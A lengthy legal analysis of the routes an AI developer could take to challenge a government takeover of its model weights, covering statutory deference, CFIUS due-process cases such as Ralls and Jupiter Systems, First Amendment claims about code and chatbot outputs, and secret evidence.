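In all these cases the government was labelling a Chinese company, and it never claimed that an attack was hours away. A judge would probably excuse a short memo written after an emergency seizure more readily than one the Pentagon had months to write. The developer could still point out a factual mistake or a missing explanation.

Such a victory may also be temporary, because officials can justify the same action with a better memo. In *Hesai* (2026), which concerned another company on the Pentagon's list, the D.C. Circuit found that the government had broken the law but left the designation in place while officials corrected the error. A developer should argue that this approach makes no sense for model weights, since officials could copy or use them while preparing a new explanation.

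### Reading statutes after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years, courts also deferred to agencies on the law. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), if a statute was ambiguous, a judge had to accept a reasonable reading by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that the APA requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still learn from an agency's interpretation, especially one that officials have held consistently since Congress passed the law.

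The decision left in place courts' deference to agencies on facts and policy. It also recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, for instance by letting it do what is "appropriate". The judge then decides how wide that discretion is and whether the agency stayed within it. Title I of the DPA gives officials wide discretion over whether to act, but courts decide what "allocate" means.

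A developer should therefore separate legal points from factual ones that officials have combined. Suppose the government says that the investor with 12% of the shares has an "interest" in the weights under IEEPA. The judge would owe officials no deference on whether an ordinary shareholding can amount to such an interest, because that is a legal question. But if officials infer from intelligence reports that this investor has a secret agreement to obtain the weights, the judge would probably accept that factual conclusion as long as the inference is reasonable.

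Contreras interpreted "affiliated" independently in 2021, when *Chevron* was still law, so *Loper Bright* may change security cases less than its reputation suggests. A court that reads a statute independently can also still rule against the company, as the D.C. Circuit did when it used dictionaries to rule against Anthropic. The government can also ask Congress to change the wording. The current law on Chinese military companies defines "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association", which is close to the reading Contreras rejected.

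### Four justifications for a takeover

After the Friday-evening order, officials might make four claims, which would probably receive decreasing amounts of deference.

A judge would be very reluctant to reject the government's claim that a model can aid cyberattacks, because it is a prediction about danger. After *Humanitarian Law Project*, officials would not have to identify a planned attack. But part of the claim is testable, because engineers can measure whether the model can break into a practice network. If officials reported that it had done so with its safeguards on, but the test logs showed they were off, the developer could rely on the WuXi decision to dispute the report. The developer would have much less chance of successfully disputing who might use the model or how much damage they would do.

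If the government says the company will not cooperate, a judge would probably treat this partly as a prediction, like the Navy's judgment about Egan, and partly as a claim about past events, which the company's emails may contradict. Officials have sometimes asked for deference on what another person meant. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' from 'demonstrably false premise'* (2026) describes a hearing about Senator Mark Kelly, who had said that people can refuse illegal orders. Judges asked how Hegseth could conclude that Kelly was encouraging people to disobey lawful orders, and a government lawyer replied that this was Hegseth's "inference". A defence secretary has no special expertise in interpreting a senator's public statement or a company's emails. The developer's best protection is a written offer, made before the seizure if possible, that states exactly what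 access it would give.

The government may claim that it must own the developer or its model because milder steps, such as supervised access or a priority order, would not be enough. How much a court defers to that claim depends heavily on the statute. FASCSA requires a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, so a judge can ask what officials considered. Even with that requirement, the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's decision to stop using Anthropic's products. But when the Pentagon stops using a product, it controls only its own systems and contracts. Officials should have to explain more if they take the product, particularly if the company has offered to run the model for them. Title I of the DPA has no general requirement to try milder measures first, so a company challenging a takeover under Title I would do better to argue that the act does not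 allow ownership at all.

If the government claims that a statute authorizes the takeover, a judge reviewing an agency's order would owe that interpretation no deference under *Loper Bright*. The interpretation would also carry little persuasive weight if officials first adopted it at the time of the seizure. If the president signed the order, however, the company might have only an ultra vires claim, which argues that the president exceeded his legal authority. The test for such claims is so strict that a doubtful reading of the statute can survive it almost as easily as it would survive deferential review.

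The government will try to present its claims that officials needed to own the model and that Congress let them take it as part of its claim that the threat is severe. In Anthropic's case, the government's lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that deference is "at its apex" for predictive assessments of national security, according to Law&Crime. A developer should ask the judge to rule on each claim separately, because a severe threat does not prove the other two.

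### Deferring on operations but not on sanctions

A Just Security article proposes a way to reconcile *Hawaii* with the census case. Judges would defer strongly when officials make an operational judgment, such as whether to use Claude on military systems. When officials impose a legal sanction, judges would ask whether the record supports or contradicts the security reason and whether that reason fits the consequences. Under this approach, the Pentagon could stop using Claude, but it would have to justify telling other companies to avoid Anthropic.

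The proposal works well for a blacklist but less well for a takeover. Officials who seize a model may not want to punish anyone, and they would call the seizure operational because the military needs the model. Truman could have described his seizure of the steel mills the same way. If courts deferred whenever the government called an action operational, they might defer more to a seizure, the most drastic act against a company, than to a ban on buying its products.

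Courts would do better to ask whose property or conduct the decision controls. The military deserves wide latitude over its own networks, but much less when it takes something from an outside company. The proposal's test of fit would still be useful. For example, if officials said they needed the weights to defend government networks and then gave a copy to a rival developer, the transfer would have little to do with the stated purpose.

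In his dissent in the census case, Justice Clarence Thomas made the main objection to courts considering accusations that the executive acted in bad faith. Political opponents can always make such accusations, so a court that considers them may end up doing so in almost every case. The problem would be worse in an emergency, when a developer could use the accusation to demand officials' emails and testimony while those officials were trying to stop an attack.

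Existing rules limit that danger. A judge normally considers only the agency's record, and a challenger needs a strong showing of bad faith to go beyond it. In the census case, the Supreme Court blocked the challengers from questioning Ross under oath, but they still won using documents and his staff's testimony. A judge reviewing a takeover could likewise start with the officials' papers and ask for more only if those papers contradicted the stated reason.

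This answers much of Thomas's objection, but it means that courts reviewing for pretext will mainly catch careless officials. A government that prepared a consistent file before the seizure would probably survive review, whatever its real motive. A developer without documents that contradict the official explanation should leave bad faith out of its first filing, because a weak accusation could damage its credibility on its stronger statutory argument.

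## Ownership orders and the right to notice and a reply

When officials act against a company because of its foreign ownership, the company can do almost nothing in court to dispute the claimed security risk, because Congress has barred courts from reviewing the president's findings. It can still challenge the procedure under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take property without due process. The company usually claims that officials never showed it their evidence or let it reply.

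### Section 721, step by step

CFIUS can examine any merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreign person control of a US business. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), CFIUS can also examine some smaller investments in businesses related to critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The parties must report certain deals and may report others. If CFIUS clears a deal in writing, officials generally cannot reopen it. If the parties never report a deal, CFIUS can start a review itself, however long ago the deal closed.

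CFIUS normally has 45 days to review a deal and another 45 to investigate any threat it finds. It can impose conditions on the parties in the meantime, but only the president can prohibit the deal, and he has 15 days to decide after the investigation. He must find credible evidence that the foreign owner might act in a way that threatens national security. He must also find that no other law, apart from IEEPA, gives him adequate power to deal with the threat. If the deal has already closed, he usually orders the foreign owner to sell. If the owner doesn't sell, the attorney general can ask a district court to force a sale.

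Under section 721, the president's action and findings "shall not be subject to judicial review". Anyone challenging any other step under that section must sue in the D.C. Circuit. The ban on review may protect even a president who goes beyond the statute. In *Ralls v. CFIUS*, the leading case, a district judge held that the ban blocked a claim that the president had done so, and the owner did not appeal that point.

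### Which developers are within reach

The CFIUS statute can't be used against a US developer with no foreign investors or, in most cases, against one whose only foreign investment CFIUS has already cleared. It clearly covers a California company that a Chinese firm has bought outright.

CFIUS may or may not have authority over the 12% stake in the Friday-evening case. As under IEEPA, the investor's rights matter more than the size of its stake. If the investor can veto major decisions, officials could argue that it has control. Otherwise they would have to show that the developer handles something like a critical technology, a category that depends largely on export control lists. They would also have to show that the investor has a board seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in how the company uses the technology. A passive stake without any of these rights is probably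 outside CFIUS's authority.

Even a covered stake gives officials limited power over the rest of the company. CFIUS can impose conditions only to reduce a threat that arises from the deal. It could, for example, order the company to keep the investor's staff away from the weights. An order to give the weights to the government would be much harder to justify, because making the investor sell its shares would remove the threat without taking the company's property. No court has ruled on such a condition. A company facing one could offer to buy out the investor immediately, which would leave CFIUS with little to regulate.

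Companies can agree to more than CFIUS could force on them. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the two companies gave the government a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. They wanted the deal approved, so they had no reason to ask a court whether section 721 allows the government to demand such a share. A developer that badly needed foreign money might accept similar terms.

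### The Oregon wind farms

In March 2012, Ralls, an American company, bought four small firms with rights to build wind farms in Oregon. Ralls's two Chinese owners were executives of the Sany group, which makes wind turbines. One site was inside restricted Navy airspace, and the other three were within seven miles of it. Ralls moved the first site at the Navy's request, but it was still inside the airspace. The government later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace.

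Ralls reported the purchase in June, after CFIUS warned that the Pentagon would file a notice if Ralls did not. Ralls answered questions and gave a presentation, but officials never showed the company their evidence. On July 25, CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building and stay off the sites. Eight days later, CFIUS also forbade it to sell the projects until it had removed everything from the sites, including the concrete foundations. On September 28, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell within 90 days.

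A district judge dismissed Ralls's due process claim, partly because the company had bought the property knowing that the president might veto the deal. Henderson (2014), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, rejected that reasoning. Ralls had acquired full property rights under Oregon law when the deal closed, and the government cannot avoid due process by announcing that it may take property later. By the same logic, a general warning that officials might seize frontier models would not take away a developer's right to a hearing.

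The court held that before the president prohibits a deal, the government must tell the owner about the proposed action, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to rebut that evidence. CFIUS can do this on the president's behalf and need not disclose classified evidence. Ralls did not have to prove that its answer would have changed the president's mind.

Henderson also let Ralls challenge the committee's August order, which had lasted only 57 days before the president replaced it. Under the deadlines of the time, no such order could last more than 90 days, so none would have reached the Supreme Court before it expired. A developer could use this part of the ruling if officials issued a series of short-term orders and then argued that each challenge had come too late.

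Ralls did not get its wind farms back. On remand, a district judge told CFIUS to hand over the unclassified material and list anything it withheld under executive privilege, according to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. Obama's order stayed in force meanwhile. The judge also refused to let Ralls sell the projects, worth $6 million, for $50,000.

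The two sides settled in 2015. Ralls still had to sell, but it could choose the buyer, fDi Intelligence reported. Ralls also said it could use Sany turbines in its other US projects (Martin 2015, *CFIUS*). The law firm Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* suggests the government settled partly to avoid a ruling on whether CFIUS could issue binding orders without the president. The parties did not disclose whether Ralls received any money.

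### A receiver for Jupiter Systems

After *Ralls*, CFIUS began sending companies "due process letters", which set out its concerns and, as far as possible, the unclassified information behind them. No court tested these letters until 2026, in a case that put a receiver in charge of an American technology company.

Jupiter Systems, in Hayward, California, makes equipment that displays many video feeds on a wall of screens. Its customers include US defence and intelligence agencies. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter in February 2020 without telling CFIUS. In 2024, CFIUS asked for a notice of the deal. CFIUS found that a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies indirectly held an interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors. On July 8, 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days.

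Parts of the order applied before any sale. Suirui's staff immediately lost access to Jupiter's source code, computer systems and US buildings unless CFIUS approved it. Suirui also had to destroy or transfer any Jupiter source code it held, according to Wiley's *President Trump Issues CFIUS Divestment Order of Chinese-owned Jupiter Systems* (2025). The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that government staff could enter Jupiter's US sites to inspect or copy records and to audit its systems and data. If an order against an AI developer included such a clause, officials might argue that it lets them copy model weights.

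CFIUS extended the deadline twice, until February 3, 2026, according to the complaint the Department of Justice (2026) filed six days later. This was the government's first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order under section 721. Government lawyers asked for a receiver to run Jupiter under the court's supervision until the case ended.

Suirui and Jupiter replied that CFIUS had violated due process by sending them only a summary of its evidence. The government argued that the district court could not consider this defence, because section 721 sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit. The court disagreed on May 26, because the clause covers a "civil action challenging" a decision and the companies had not brought one; the government was suing them. The court relied on *McLaughlin*, the Supreme Court's 2025 decision about unwanted faxes. The government had cited *Yakus v. United States* (1944),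 a case on wartime price controls, but in that case Congress had expressly told other courts not to consider whether the controls were valid. The question was new, according to Notice & Comment's *The Right to Raise Due Process Defenses in CFIUS Enforcement Actions*, and other courts may have to decide it again.

The court rejected the defence because CFIUS's letters had disclosed its concerns and the unclassified evidence, and the companies had been able to answer. The court also found that Suirui's control created a continuing risk, although the government had not proved any misconduct. Suirui kept its ownership but lost control of the company. Jupiter Systems (2026) told its customers that the court had appointed a restructuring specialist to manage the business day to day.

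This is the closest recent example of a court removing an American technology company's managers from its owner's control on national security grounds. It would be a poor precedent for seizing a developer that Americans own. The court called the remedy extraordinary and justified it partly on the grounds that Congress had authorised a forced sale, which is more drastic, and that Suirui had repeatedly missed deadlines. A foreign company that controlled a US developer should expect similar treatment if it ignored an order to sell.

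Suirui and Jupiter appealed, and on June 3 the district court refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal. Two weeks later, the receiver reported that Jupiter's cash would run out by mid-July, according to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026). In early August, The Wire China's *Jupiter Systems, Part II* reported that the company was close to bankruptcy and that the only help it could find came from Suirui. An AI developer could decline just as fast under a receiver, since it depends on new investment and on researchers who are free to resign.

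### When officials can seize first and hear the owner later

How much process an owner should get depends on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge objected that officials had stopped his disability benefits without first holding a hearing. He lost, because he could reply in writing beforehand and have a full hearing later. Under the test, a judge weighs three things:

1. The private interest at stake.
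2. The risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far a better procedure would reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

A developer has a very strong private interest in keeping its weights. The risk of a mistake depends on what officials claim. The company can easily correct an error about how its model works, but it may know nothing about a foreign group's plans. The government's interest will usually matter most in an emergency, particularly if a warning would defeat the purpose of the seizure.

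The Supreme Court has treated movable property differently from land. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), it let officials in Puerto Rico seize a yacht without notice after finding marijuana on board, because someone could have sailed it away. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), federal officials had seized a house in Hawaii without notice, more than four years after police found drugs there. The Court held that they should have given notice first, because nobody could move the house and a court order could have stopped the owner from selling or damaging it.

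Data centres resemble the house, so officials would struggle to justify taking them without notice unless an attack was imminent. Weights are more like the yacht, because a company with an hour's warning could send them abroad or delete them. But the company could borrow an argument from the Hawaii case and say that officials could serve the notice together with a court order against moving or deleting the weights, and hear its reply the next day. This would not satisfy officials if they thought the company would disobey the order, or if hackers were already inside its network.

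Officials using IEEPA can cite *Global Relief*, in which the Seventh Circuit accepted that the government could freeze an Illinois charity's assets first and hear from the charity afterwards. However, the government can unfreeze a bank account if it was wrong, whereas a later hearing cannot restore the secrecy of model weights that officials have copied. No court has considered this difference, but it is a good reason to insist on a hearing before any copying, even if officials have already taken control of the buildings.

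Courts can also disagree about whether an emergency exists. In Anthropic's two cases, Judge Lin found no urgency that justified skipping notice, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that the company could reply after it was excluded. A claim to notice and a reply would help a developer less against an act of Congress, because courts do not usually require legislators to hear from the people a law affects.

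### Winning on procedure

The *Ralls* rule came from cases about terrorist designations. The groups that won those cases gained little at first. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have given an Iranian opposition group notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before designating it. The property at stake was a small bank account. The court left the designation in force while the secretary of state, Colin Powell, heard the group's side. Powell kept the designation, and the group lost another court challenge in 2004.

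The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, which the State Department regarded as the same organisation, asked the government to remove it from the list in 2008. The secretary refused without first showing it the unclassified material. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit found that this violated due process and rejected the government's argument that no reply would have made a difference, but it again left the designation in force. Nearly two years later, the secretary had still not made a new decision, so the court gave her four months to make one. She removed the group in September 2012, shortly before the deadline.

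Lawyers call this remedy remand without vacatur. The D.C. Circuit used it again in August 2026 for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon had listed Hesai as a Chinese military company in January 2024 without warning. Garcia (2026) wrote for the court that the Pentagon should first have given Hesai notice of the unclassified material and a chance to respond, and that the error was not harmless. Todd (2026) reported in *Litigators of the Week* that Hesai was still on the list three days later.

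WuXi AppTec did better because it challenged the Pentagon's evidence, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked its designation that month. An agency can fix a lack of notice by sending a letter, but it needs new facts to fix a false finding. A seized developer should therefore plead a factual or statutory error as well as the lack of notice whenever it can.

If the company wins only on its notice claim, it should ask the judge to set a deadline for the new decision and to bar officials from using or sharing the weights until then. Without a deadline, it might wait as long as the Iranian group did.

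A procedural claim can still be worth bringing. The unclassified file may show that officials misread a test result or relied on an old version of the model, which would give the company a stronger claim than lack of notice. A second decision also takes time, and a new administration might see the threat differently, a point Notice & Comment makes about orders to sell. The company could use that time to negotiate, as Ralls did when it won the right to choose its buyer. But officials can usually satisfy a court by sending a proper letter and reading the reply, so a procedural claim alone is unlikely to reverse the takeover.

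## Free speech claims over models and code

A developer seized by the government would also seriously consider First Amendment claims, because the government can't fix a free speech violation by sending a letter, as it can with a lack of notice. The First Amendment could support three separate claims.

| Claim | What the company must prove | How the government could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation: the takeover punishes the company for its speech | The Constitution protects the speech, the takeover would deter an ordinary speaker, and the speech was a substantial motive | By proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech |
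| Compelled speech: the order makes the company say something, or build a model that does | The required work expresses a message, and the company cannot refuse | By showing that the order concerns what the model does, or requires only plain facts for customers |
| Suppression: the order stops the company publishing code or model output | The code or output counts as speech, and the order restricts it | By showing that the order targets what the code does and restricts little more speech than necessary |

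Retaliation is the simplest claim for an AI developer because it does not depend on whether a model is speech. A chief executive's essay about autonomous weapons is protected whether or not model weights are. The difficulty is proving motive, and Anthropic won on that issue in California but lost in Washington. In her August ruling for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision against federal employees' unions. The presidential order in that case contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate basis in national security, so hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points were not enough to prove retaliation. A court might uphold a neutrally worded takeover order for the same reason.

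### When code counts as speech

The other two claims depend partly on whether a model, or the work of making one, is speech. The nearest precedents concern ordinary software. Daniel Bernstein, a professor, wanted to publish the code for an encryption algorithm, but export rules required a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code, the version people can read, was expressive as cryptographers used it. The panel took no position on object code, the version a computer runs, because the record did not show anyone using it to express ideas. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the dispute ended without a new ruling, so the opinion is not binding.

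Peter Junger, another professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court said judges should consider what code does when deciding whether a regulation is justified. It called for intermediate scrutiny, under which a law survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

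In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate with each other through source code and object code. It still upheld a ban on distributing the program, because the ban applied to the program's ability to unlock discs and not to any idea it conveyed. The court also said that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech.

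The Third Circuit narrowed the theory further in February 2026. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to send such files to unlicensed residents. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, so a challenger must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Judges should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys. She rejected the comparison of code to a musical score because writing a score does not by itself make anything happen.

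Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or how people used them, and it had turned down a chance to add those details. The Third Circuit refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code even without further signs of expressiveness. The Court told New Jersey to respond by October 26. A single justice can prompt such a request, so it does not mean the Court will take the case (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

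### Weights, training choices and outputs

None of these rulings concerned model weights. A developer that keeps its weights secret would probably struggle under the Third Circuit's test, because the weights are numbers that nobody can read as text and the company uses them to run a model. The argument is stronger for openly released weights, since researchers download them, study them and publish what they find. A developer relying on this argument should describe those uses in its complaint, which Defense Distributed failed to do.

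Even if weights are speech, copying them does not silence anyone. The company would need to show that officials had also forbidden it to release the model, taken its only copy, or shut down the data centres that run its chatbot. An order not to publish research would be easier to challenge, because courts presume that orders blocking publication in advance are invalid. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped that case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

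Training choices have a stronger claim to protection than the weights themselves. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. But the majority also said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that *Moody* also protects a developer's choices about training data, alignment objectives and guardrails.

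This argument is fairly persuasive for a rule that people at the company deliberately wrote, such as an instruction to refuse to help with mass surveillance. It is weaker for behaviour that emerged from training without anyone choosing it. Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a platform makes an expressive choice at all when it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position at a September event held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), saying that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive.

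Lower courts are still deciding how broadly *Moody* applies. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused requests from TikTok, Meta and YouTube to block California's limits on personalised social media feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticised the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block content but not its decision to recommend it. If other judges made the same distinction, a model's refusals might get more protection than its ordinary answers, because refusing a request resembles blocking a post.

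The leading case on outputs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued after her teenage son, who had been using the company's chatbots, killed himself. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reports that a Florida judge agreed the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but declined at that early stage to hold that those words were speech. The case settled without resolving that question, according to Lyons (2026) in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review wrote that courts had still given no definitive guidance. The question has since come up in a suit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

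Those lawsuits seek to hold companies responsible for harm to individuals. A speech claim would be more sympathetic if the government took over a chatbot to control its answers about politics. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that without any protection for outputs, officials could ban chatbots that produce criticism of the administration. Users could also sue in their own names, as TikTok's users did, and government-appointed managers would have no power to drop their case.

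### An order to change the model

If officials used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make a developer retrain its model to stop refusing certain military tasks, the company could argue that the order compelled speech. No court has ruled on such an order. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 when the FBI sought its help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI found another way into the phone before a court ruled on the argument.

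The developer's best precedent is *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. But Colorado had agreed that the websites would be expressive. The federal government would not concede that about a model, and would cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), which upheld a law requiring universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal funds. The Court said the law regulated what law schools had to do, not what they had to say, even though they might have to send emails on the recruiters' behalf.

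The result would probably depend on the change officials wanted. An order to make a model guide drones more reliably concerns function, and under *Corley* the code involved might not be speech. An order to make a public chatbot defend the government's policies would dictate a message. An order to remove a refusal falls between the two. The refusal may express the company's view about acceptable warfare, but to a commander it is also a feature that stops the software working. A court that followed the D.C. Circuit's approach to Anthropic would probably emphasise the refusal's effect on whether the software works.

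California imposes a milder kind of compulsion by requiring AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it. The judge found that the law probably compelled only commercial speech because it informed people choosing between AI models, as The Volokh Conspiracy explains. The judge still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to MLex (2026), and xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, Lawfare reports. Even if California wins, a lenient test for facts disclosed to customers would not justify an order to change how a model behaves.

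Officials can also avoid the compelled speech claim by seizing the weights and retraining the model with their own staff, because they would not be making the company write or say anything. The company might then object only if officials presented the altered model's output as the company's own speech. A complete seizure could therefore be easier to defend against this claim than an order that leaves the company in charge.

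### Closing a bookstore

The government's broadest answer is that seizing a business regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. The government would rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). Investigators in New York state found prostitution at an adult bookstore, and officials sought to close it for a year under a public health law. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, because the illegal activity had nothing to do with selling books and the owner could sell the same books elsewhere.

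Officials who seize a model because it can hack into power stations could make a similar argument. Newspapers must also obey general laws, and a developer should not expect immunity because its product generates text. But *Arcara* left room for First Amendment review when the penalized conduct has an expressive element, or when a law disproportionately burdens people engaged in protected speech. An order under a general statute such as the DPA may avoid both exceptions. An order that singles out chatbot makers is more open to First Amendment review, particularly if it leaves the company no other way to reach the public.

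*Arcara* is also of little help to officials if the security reason is a pretext. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately that the case would have been different if the authorities had used the health law as an excuse to close a shop whose books they disliked. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a New York official had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the gun-rights group because of its advocacy. The Court let the group sue even though the official was regulating business relationships.

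### The forced sale of TikTok

The Supreme Court considered a transfer of corporate control in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). A 2024 law that named TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, made it illegal from January 19, 2025 to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. The president had to determine that a sale ended both Chinese control and any cooperation over the recommendation algorithm. The companies said that they could not complete a sale in the 270 days allowed, so the law was in effect a ban. The government did not dispute this.

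TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored law, and still upheld the law. The Supreme Court heard argument on January 10 and upheld the law a week later.

The justices were not sure that the First Amendment applied. TikTok could not identify any case in which the Court had treated a regulation of corporate control as a direct regulation of expression. The justices assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech enough to need review, but they applied intermediate rather than strict scrutiny because the law did not depend on what anyone said on TikTok, and TikTok could not escape it by changing its content. The government's main reason for the law, to stop China from collecting personal data about 170 million American users,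 also had nothing to do with content.

The law passed that test fairly comfortably. China had an important incentive and the legal power to demand the data, and the Court deferred to Congress's prediction that China might do so, even if it had not yet. TikTok proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing. The Court replied that intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive option, and that Congress had allowed TikTok to keep operating if ByteDance sold it.

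Congress had also feared that China would secretly manipulate what Americans saw. TikTok argued that this concern was about content, so the whole law should face strict scrutiny. The Court avoided the question by finding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. It noted that the House report focused overwhelmingly on data collection and that both chambers had approved the law by large majorities.

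In separate opinions, Justice Sotomayor thought the First Amendment clearly applied, and Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral. He observed that what one person calls "covert content manipulation" another calls "editorial discretion". He still agreed with the result because he considered the data threat compelling.

Government lawyers would cite *TikTok* to argue that a change of ownership deserves at most intermediate scrutiny. The developer could respond that the Court stressed that its holding was narrow and said that a law targeting any other speaker would need separate consideration. The Court was reviewing an act of Congress aimed at a foreign adversary, and an order against an American developer might involve neither Congress nor a foreign adversary. The foreign investor in the Friday-evening case would add little to the company's claim, because foreign organisations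 operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

The developer's best argument is that a takeover differs from the TikTok law, which ended China's control of the app without giving control to the US government. If officials or their chosen managers ran a chatbot that millions of people consult, the government could quietly change the chatbot's answers. That danger is much closer to censorship than a forced sale to a private buyer is.

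### Capability or safety rules

These cases suggest that the stated target of a takeover would matter a great deal. Compare two versions of the Friday-evening order:

- **Capability:** Officials say that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in power grids, and they take the weights to keep them from attackers. The company's opinions are irrelevant to this reason. *Arcara* and *TikTok* both favour the government, and any speech claim would probably fail unless the company could prove a hidden motive.
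- **Safety rules:** Officials say that the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons are "ideological", and they take control to remove them. The company could argue retaliation and, if its own staff had to do the work, compelled speech. A judge who considered the restrictions expressive might apply strict scrutiny, because officials would be acting against a viewpoint.

Real orders are likely to mix the two. *TikTok* would then help the government if it had good evidence that it would have acted on capability alone. The company could rebut that with evidence such as a rival's equally dangerous model that officials left alone. A single omission like this could help prove retaliation but would not settle the matter, because the *TikTok* Court said that Congress need not address every part of a problem at once.

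A retaliation claim works best against an executive order, because a judge can examine what officials said and wrote. Courts are much less willing to look for a bad motive behind an act of Congress. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards, holding that some legislators' alleged motives were not grounds for striking down an otherwise valid law. A developer named in a statute would do better to show that the text itself restricts speech.

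### What the company would get if it won

A court normally fixes only the violation it finds. If the government took the weights for a valid security reason and also ordered the company to retrain its model to stop refusing requests, a judge could block the retraining and leave the weights with the government. If the order also banned the company from publishing research, the judge could lift that ban without making the government return any servers.

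A successful retaliation claim could achieve more, because the whole takeover was unlawful if officials would have seized nothing but for the company's speech. The company could then ask for the return of its data centres and the deletion of every copy of the weights. But a court would probably, as Lin did in March, leave the government free to issue a new order for a different reason. The company could argue that the new reason was a pretext, especially if the government gave it only after losing.

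The company should not count on damages from the officials involved, because the Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people cannot sue federal officers personally for money over First Amendment retaliation. Its lawyers should therefore ask the court to prohibit specific actions while the case continues, such as retraining the seized model or releasing an altered version under the company's name.

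## Secret evidence and the state secrets privilege

To prove that the government had a hidden motive or was mistaken about the company's model, a company may need classified documents. Government lawyers can withhold secret evidence by claiming the state secrets privilege, in which case neither side may use it. Or they can rely on the evidence by showing it to the judge in private and asking for a ruling based partly on it. Lawyers call this ex parte (only one side takes part), in camera (in the judge's chambers) review.

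Secret evidence and the state secrets privilege are easy to confuse because judges also read secret statements privately when deciding whether a privilege claim is valid. Suppose an intelligence report describes a secret agreement that would give the 12% investor the developer's weights. Officials who withhold the report under the privilege cannot use it to prove the agreement. If they instead rely on it as secret evidence, the company may lose because of a document its lawyers have never read.

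| | Evidence withheld | Evidence shown only to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads it | Sometimes not even the judge | The judge |
| Whether it can help prove the government's case | No, although its absence can end the suit | Yes |
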